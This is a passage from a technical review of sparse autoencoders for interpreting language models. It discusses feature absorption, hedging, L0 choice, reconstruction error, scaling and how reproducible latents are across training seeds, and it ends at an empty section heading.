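In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for individual names and still kept a general latent without these gaps.

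The difference was also large on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained less of the variance (70%, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

The protection depends on where the latents are in the list. If a parent and child are both between positions 30,721 and 65,536, every prefix contains both or neither, so the loss does nothing to stop absorption between them. More than half of the main dictionary's latents are in this last block. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing the prefix lengths at random during training, which would separate more pairs, but the fixed prefixes scored slightly better. The small prefixes can also cause feature hedging, in which early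 latents mix in parts of narrower concepts.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent does. This rules out full absorption between the two, although the parent could still fire too weakly.

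Cao and colleagues count two latents as parent and child only if they fire together and the parent's decoder direction helps reconstruct the child's concept. The second condition is needed because unrelated latents can fire together. In one of the trained dictionaries, a latent for time words such as "today" also fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" fired. To encourage parents to help with reconstruction, the training loss is Matryoshka-style: each layer of the tree, together with all earlier layers, must reconstruct the activation.

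The gating creates a new way for latents to die, because a child assigned to an inactive parent never fires. During training, Cao and colleagues periodically move dead children to parents that fire often or leave large errors. In one four-layer run, this reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero, whereas 8% of latents in the third layer were dead without it. Even so, they report that Tree SAEs generally have more dead latents than other designs.

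The researchers tested dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either, and training one took less than three hours on an A100 GPU. When the researchers used linear probes to check pairs of latents, substantially more pairs passed as parent and child in Tree SAEs. Part of this advantage is built into the test, because it uses the same two conditions as the Tree SAE design.

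A tree also allows each latent only one parent, while many concepts belong to several categories. "Short" starts with S and is an adjective, but neither category contains the other. If the "short" latent is a child of the S latent, the gating doesn't stop it from absorbing the adjective direction. Only the layered loss discourages that, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and only if the adjective latent is in an earlier layer.

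## What happens when a dictionary is too small or its sparsity is set wrongly?

A narrower dictionary has less absorption, because it has less room for specialised latents, but it has more of another error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this error feature hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Language models probably have more features than any dictionary has latents, so some features have no latent. Another latent can then lower the reconstruction error by including part of a missing feature that tends to occur with its own. For example, a latent for dogs might also add a little of the "leash" feature to the reconstruction whenever it is active.

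| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Term of the loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Which features have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect of more width | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder of the affected latent | The encoder changes, the decoder does not | Both take on the same mixture |
| Relation between the features | A hierarchy | Any correlation |

### One latent for two features

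The smallest example has two features with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, both of length one and at right angles. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with feature 2 on 10%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The dictionary has a single latent with no biases, and its encoder and decoder are tied, meaning that they share one direction:

$$d = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The reconstruction is the projection of the activation onto $d$. When only feature 1 is present, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. When both are present, it is $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error is therefore

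$$E(\theta) = 0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A faithful latent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.100, all of it from tokens where feature 2 is present but not reconstructed. The derivative of the error is zero at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta \approx 16.8°$, so the best latent is about $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$, with an error of 0.070. If feature 1 instead occurs alone on 10% of tokens and with feature 2 on 30%, the best latent is close to an equal mixture of the two features, which reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.046.

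Some mixing of the two features reduces the total error, however rarely feature 2 occurs. A small tilt $\theta$ adds an error of about $0.3\theta^2$ on tokens with feature 1 alone and removes about $0.2\theta$ on tokens with both, so the reduction is always larger than the increase when the tilt is small enough. A sparsity penalty hardly changes this, because the latent fires on the same 40% of tokens whether or not it mixes the features.

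Trained SAEs fit the calculation well. The researchers trained a single-latent SAE on data where feature 1 was present 25% of the time and feature 2 accompanied it in a fifth of those cases. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, close to the 0.24 given by the formula.

### Correlated features and the decoder bias

Features need not form a hierarchy for hedging to occur. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present, and the dictionary also has a decoder bias. The error is then lowest if the bias equals the average activation when the latent is silent, and the decoder direction equals the difference between the averages with and without feature 1. The amount of feature 2 in the decoder direction is

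$$P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$$

The table applies this to the four cases that the researchers tested.

| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$, also its amount in the bias | Its amount in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Child | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

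The trained SAEs mixed in feature 2 with the signs shown. When the features were independent, the bias did contain feature 2, at a strength of 0.2. The bias works like a latent that is always on, so every feature without its own latent leaks into the bias.

A strong L1 penalty stopped the single latent from mixing in feature 2 only when the two features were positively correlated. In that case, adding feature 2 to the encoder makes the latent fire on tokens that have feature 2 alone, which the penalty discourages. When the correlation is negative, the encoder contains a negative component of feature 2, which causes no extra firing, so the penalty has no effect on it. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly under either correlation. For parent and child features, a second latent would replace hedging with absorption.

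### Measuring hedging in language models

If old latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts when the dictionary gains latents for those features. The researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new latent responded to CSS style sheets linked in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links.

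Their general measure, the hedging degree, compares two continuations of the same dictionary:

1. They add 64 latents to a trained dictionary of $L$ latents and train it on another 250 million tokens.
2. They train the original dictionary on the same tokens without adding anything.
3. For each original latent, they take the difference $\delta_i$ between its decoder directions in the two dictionaries.
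4. They measure how much of $\delta_i$ lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtract the amount that lies in a space spanned by 64 random directions.

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\big)$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the space in question. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

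The researchers studied dictionaries with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and checked the results on Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging fell as width grew and was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. BatchTopK dictionaries hedged more than L1 dictionaries, possibly because the L1 penalty suppresses mixtures of positively correlated features. Layer choice made little difference.

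The hedging degree is better for detecting hedging than for measuring how much remains at a given width. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only 0.1%, so the average change per latent could fall with width even if the latents stayed just as mixed. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because decoder directions tend to lie where activations vary most, and even meaningless changes to them may overlap more with new latents than with random directions. A small positive value in a wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence of hedging.

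### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still hedge if too few of them may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features at right angles, each present on 40% of samples, so that two are present on average. The first feature is correlated with each of the others. An SAE with five latents recovered all the features at an L0 of 2. Another SAE started at the correct solution and was trained at an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature, with the same sign as that feature's correlation with it, but no part of one another. At an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

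The proof that training moves away from the correct dictionary generalises the argument about small tilts. Suppose that on some tokens latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among those allowed to fire. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on these tokens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the added error on other tokens grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes an SAE without biases and requires only that the features sometimes occur together. In the experiments, however, mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero, probably because a bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

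Negative correlations may do the most harm, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Adding such a latent to a model's activations would shift them in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. They suspect this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

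Setting L0 too high causes a less systematic error than setting it too low. When more latents are allowed to fire than there are features present, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and training may settle on a wrong one. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* illustrates this with 20 features, about five of them present per sample. At an L0 of 4, the dictionary mixed one feature into all the others. This did not happen at 6 or 8, though the latents were slightly wrong at 6 and most were badly wrong at 8. In the larger experiment, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, every latent was affected at an L0 of 5, but many were still correct at 18.

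The damage from a low L0 is also harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

Since mixing puts the same features into many latents, it should make decoder directions more alike. If two latents for unrelated features each contain an amount 0.3 of a third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore train dictionaries at many values of L0 and compare the average absolute similarity over all pairs of latents:

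$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

On the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. It was still roughly lowest there when the 50 features were placed in 40 dimensions, so the features themselves overlapped.

The measure identified the right L0 less precisely on language models. With dictionaries of 32,768 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at an L0 just above that point. But $c_{\text{dec}}$ for Gemma-2-2B was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure alongside other tests to rule out a bad L0, especially one that is too low. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning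 on language models.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. In a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU dictionaries, which learn a threshold for each latent, lost much less probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK dictionaries did.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is about 200–250. Most of the published dictionaries they checked had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that researchers generally set it too low. McDougall and colleagues trained the newer Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with L0 targets still below this range, between 10 and 150. Google recommends 30–60 for most purposes on *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a page that accompanies some of these dictionaries.

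This conclusion is plausible for sparse probing, but the evidence is too narrow to extend it to published dictionaries in general. The estimates come from a few layers of two small models and from one dictionary width, and the right L0 depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, but they still contained parts of the other 25. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, results were also better at an L0 of 100 or less.

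### Balancing hedging against absorption

The small prefixes that protect Matryoshka SAEs from absorption act as narrow dictionaries, so hedging occurs in them. Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the encoder of the parent's latent, while absorption adds a negative one.

*Feature Hedging* uses this opposition to cancel the errors by giving each level of the Matryoshka loss its own weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

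One test used a parent feature with three equally common children and a single inner level containing only the parent's latent. An inner weight of 0.25 made the dictionary almost perfect. When the children instead accompanied 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent's latent still hedged towards the most common child, and absorption by the rarest child suppressed some of its firing.

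On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the smallest level has 0.32 times the weight of the largest. The SAE trained with this multiple did better than both the ordinary SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of whether ablating the latents for one class leaves other classes intact. Its absorption also stayed low. Larger multiples did better on a related test, which removes spurious correlations from a classifier, and the researchers could not fully explain why the best multiple differed between the two tests.

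### If there is no definite number of features

The argument so far assumes a fixed list of features, which gives both width and L0 a correct value. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, another forum post, calls the true L0 the only valid one. A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* raised the possibility that the list is nearly endless, with ever rarer features. The reply was that no dictionary could then be wide enough, but that the number of features present on any one input would hopefully still be small.

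That hope depends on how quickly the features become rare. The average number present, the true L0, is the sum of their probabilities. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to $1/i^s$, the sum is finite only when $s$ is greater than 1. Otherwise the true L0 grows without limit as the list gets longer. A dictionary of a given width could still have a best L0, as in the experiment with 25 latents, but that value would depend on the dictionary as much as on the model. Hedging would remain at every width, because some features would always be missing from the dictionary and the latents would mix them in.

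The argument changes more if features are not separate directions. In the SynthSAEBench paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention an alternative hypothesis in which a feature occupies a curved surface. Training for reconstruction would still push each latent to point towards the average of what the other latents leave out when it fires. On a circle, for example, each latent might cover one arc and point towards its middle. Its direction would then depend on how many latents share the circle, and no width or L0 would give the correct direction.

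## What does a dictionary leave out, and does making it larger help?

When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, hedging puts parts of the feature into other latents, and the rest is missing from the reconstruction. Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. If dark matter consists of rare features, a wider dictionary should recover them. If activations also contain structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express, extra width will help much less. Shi and colleagues warn that papers also use the term for other quantities, such as the share of a traced computation that runs through the SAE's errors, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

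### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how dictionaries improve with size on what were then their production models. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula to the results for different widths $n$ and numbers of active latents $k$. With rounded coefficients, it is

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

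Here $L$ is the share of variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term does not depend on width at all. The formula applies only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation. It gives these values:

| Width | Unexplained at $k = 32$ | Unexplained at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
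| 32,768 | 47% | 39% |
| About 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| About 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

At $k = 32$, making the dictionary 512 times as wide removes only a little over a third of the error. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach a given error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the constant term, but including it made the fit substantially better. It can't be a true lower limit on the error, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reduce the error to zero. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, on which the error falls so slowly that it looks constant. With one active latent and a dictionary of width $n$, the squared error on random noise in $d$ dimensions falls at best roughly as $n^{-2/d}$. For 1,000 dimensions, doubling the width would reduce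 it by about 0.14%.

### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). All three explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token. The training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As the compute budget grew, the best dictionary width increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

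The largest dictionary still had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examined which concepts get a latent, using 100–200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The search ran a prompt about each concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token, and had Claude describe each one. A human rater then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept.

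Common concepts almost always had a latent, but very rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because the rest of its latents were dead.

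Complete coverage would therefore take a great deal of compute. Reaching concepts ten times rarer takes ten times as many live latents. If training also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, it takes ten times as much data, so the compute grows a hundredfold.

The rule doesn't explain why rare concepts are missing. The SAEs were trained on text that closely resembled Claude's training text, so a rare concept may have appeared too seldom for an SAE to learn a latent for it, or too seldom for Claude to form a separate feature for it. A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

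### Latents spent on curves and surfaces

The frequency rule is consistent with each feature needing one latent and training covering the most common features first. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies what happens if some features can use many latents. A feature manifold is a feature that occupies a curve or surface in several dimensions instead of a single direction. Earlier work found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

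Their theory treats training as the division of a budget of $N$ latents. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and the loss when it is present is $L_i(n_i)$ if it has $n_i$ latents. The best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For an ordinary on/off feature, the first latent removes most of the loss and further latents don't reduce it. The best dictionary therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. For a feature that lies on a manifold, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. In ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle, adding latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

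Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. One more latent for feature $i$ then lowers the total loss in proportion to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, so

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features with a latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents cover only about five times as many features.

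A single manifold can waste most of a dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on/off. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in language models depends on the shape of the manifolds. For points on the surfaces of spheres with 6–8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But those points were all the same distance from the centre, as if the feature always had the same strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at roughly two latents per dimension, one for each sign, in both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Earlier work had found such variation in real representations, so the researchers call this result probably the strongest argument that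 SAEs do not waste many latents on manifolds.

Michaud and colleagues have much weaker evidence on $\alpha$. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the firing frequency of latents fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5–0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured exponents would make $\alpha$ negative. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire, so these frequencies may be poor evidence about the underlying features.

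They also looked for crowded latents directly. If many latents cover one circle, neighbouring decoder directions should be almost identical. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10–100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, that neighbour was always dead. This is good evidence against large numbers of latents on circles, but weaker evidence about surfaces with more dimensions, where latents have more room. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can fit with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.5. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

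### Predicting the error from the activation

The missing part of the activation can also be studied directly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of it a linear function of the original activation can predict. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. For an activation $x$ with the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the method has three steps:

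1. They predict the squared length of the error, $\|e\|^2$, as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.
2. They predict the error vector itself as $Bx$, where $B$ is a matrix fitted to the data.
3. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error.

Both regressions also include a constant. The first explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's size, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse in most layers. The second regression explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, and less for dictionaries that were wider or had a higher L0.

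Missing features would make the size of the error predictable. Suppose an SAE misses two features at right angles, one with strength 2 when present and the other with strength 3. The squared length of the error is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. A probe that adds 2 times the first feature's strength to 3 times the second's gives exactly these numbers. The prediction becomes less exact if strengths vary or directions overlap.

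Shrinkage could explain only part of the error's predictability. If the reconstructions were wrong only in being too short, the error would point along $x$. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the error predicted by the regression had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

The third step gives the share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the linear prediction explains:

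$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error was nearly the same at every width as long as L0 stayed fixed, so wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. In the other layers examined closely, greater width also seemed to reduce it slightly, but there were too few public dictionaries to be sure.

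The same tokens also stay hard to reconstruct as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary's squared errors, multiplied by a single constant, predicted much of the token-to-token variation in a larger dictionary's errors. Researchers could use this to estimate which tokens a wider dictionary will reconstruct poorly before they train it.

### Do the two parts of the error really differ?

The term "nonlinear error" describes the result of a regression and does not imply that the model has nonlinear features. Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether the two parts of the error differ in content.

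They first repeated the size prediction separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, across 329 dictionaries. The size of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer missing features. They then took one dictionary in which the two parts were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability.

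These differences are all in the same direction, but the second pair of results is modest. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error is not pure noise.

The reconstruction error also makes the model's predictions worse. When the researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The linear error may have mattered slightly more than its size would suggest.

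To explain the split, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that lies outside any small set of directions. The error has three sources: features that have no latent, the dense part, and mistakes in how the SAE represents the features it has learned. They suspect that the first two make up most of the linear error and the third makes up most of the nonlinear error.

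They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense part and to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The regressions separated the two well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the estimated and actual amounts. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. Even without noise, the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features. The split therefore describes the error reliably, but it may not show what causes each part.

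### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Another concern was that SAE errors might be unusually damaging for their size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model needs.

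But a random direction is a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and much of a random vector's length lies in directions where activations hardly vary. The model may be less sensitive to changes in those directions.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it towards an artificial activation with a realistic mean and covariance. They did not test SAE errors. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result because of a problem with the baseline. Moving from one activation towards another also subtracts part of the original, which has a large effect of its own.

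In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) fixed this by using the difference between two unrelated activations, either real or artificial with a realistic covariance. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with random directions, but it was much smaller with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same effect on average as the artificial baseline, for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match was worse in some other layers, and they do not explain why.

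Engels and colleagues summarise these two studies as showing that the effect disappears. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, since only one of the studies tested SAE errors and the gap varied by layer. It also doesn't show that the errors are benign. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features. We would expect SAE errors to do as much damage as such a mixture if SAEs leave out features that the model uses.

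### Rare features, other structure or weak encoders?

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, listed several possible reasons why reconstructions perform poorly: SAEs might be badly trained, they might need more active latents, part of the signal might be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Later work has made some of these reasons more plausible than others.

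Rare features are a good explanation for the part of the error that shrinks with width. They would explain the frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet, the predictable size of the error, and the decline in linear error as dictionaries grow. They don't explain why the nonlinear error stays nearly constant.

The nonlinear error might come from a weak encoder, because an SAE chooses its latents in a single step. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of trained SAEs but chose the active latents with gradient pursuit, an iterative search, keeping the number of latents on each token the same. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A better search over the existing directions is therefore not enough, though training with a stronger encoder might still have produced better directions.

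Using information from elsewhere in the model worked better. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. That could help someone tracing a computation through several layers, but most of the error remains unexplained.

The limit on active latents is another likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B needs an L0 of about 200–250, whereas Engels and colleagues made many of their comparisons at an L0 of about 60. If a token has 200 features and only 60 latents can fire, most of the features must go missing or share a latent, however wide the dictionary is. Which features go missing depends on which others are present, so a linear function of the activation could not fully predict the error. This would explain why the nonlinear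 error falls as L0 rises but hardly changes with width. It would also fit the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which the constant term shrinks only slowly as $k$ grows.

There is less direct evidence that curved or otherwise nonlinear features are the cause. A curved representation needs more latents for a finer approximation, but Shi and colleagues point out that curvature alone does not prove that some error would remain at unlimited width. They also reject the idea that features spread across several layers must cause errors at any single layer. They consider the origin of the constant term unresolved.

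### Narrowing the text instead of widening the dictionary

If rare features cause much of the error, training on a single subject should help, because concepts that are rare in general text become common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this with medical text. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on general text.

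The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general ones across the whole range of L0, and splicing them into the model did less damage to its predictions. Their errors were also less linearly predictable, as would be expected if they had recovered features that the general dictionaries missed. Example latents from the medical dictionaries include ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while examples from a Gemma Scope dictionary include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

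This supports the rare-feature explanation, but the comparison also favours the medical dictionaries because exam-style questions in a uniform format are less varied than general text. A dictionary therefore needs fewer latents to cover them. A fairer control would be a dictionary trained on an equally uniform set of texts about many subjects.

$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$, which measures nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance rather than of the total error, was higher for the medical dictionaries. The total error fell because the linear part fell by more than the nonlinear part rose. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, and conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. But the rise in nonlinear error means that even a dictionary for a single subject leaves out something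 that training on text from that subject does not recover.

The improvement in reconstruction is also only weak evidence that the medical latents are the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even a perfect reconstruction does not determine the latents. Suppose every activation lies along a single direction $v$, and choose any direction $u$ at right angles to it. Two latents with the decoder directions

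$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

reproduce any positive multiple of $v$ exactly when they fire equally, because their $u$ components cancel. Two more latents, pointing the opposite way, handle the negative multiples. This works for any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so a TopK SAE with two active latents has infinitely many perfect solutions. Near 90 degrees, the latents point almost entirely along $u$, a direction in which the activations never vary. A second dictionary built from a different $u$ would have almost nothing in common with the first, yet both would have zero error.

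## Do two training runs find the same latents?

The latents an SAE learns may depend partly on chance if many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. To test this, researchers train the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights. They then count how many latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in the other.

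### Pairing the latents

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 5 of one run has no special relation to latent 5 of the other. To find counterparts, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in run A and every one in run B. Suppose each dictionary has two latents:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B, so A1 and A2 both match B1. With a threshold of 0.7, all of A's latents count as matched, although B2 has no close counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.4, while the alternative gives 1.2. Only one of the two pairs reaches 0.7, so the share of matched latents drops to 50%.

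*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across two training runs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. The shared fraction fell when the dictionaries were wider or more latents could fire at once, and rose with longer training.

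When sparse autoencoders were trained on Pythia-160M with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

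### Why the published figures differ

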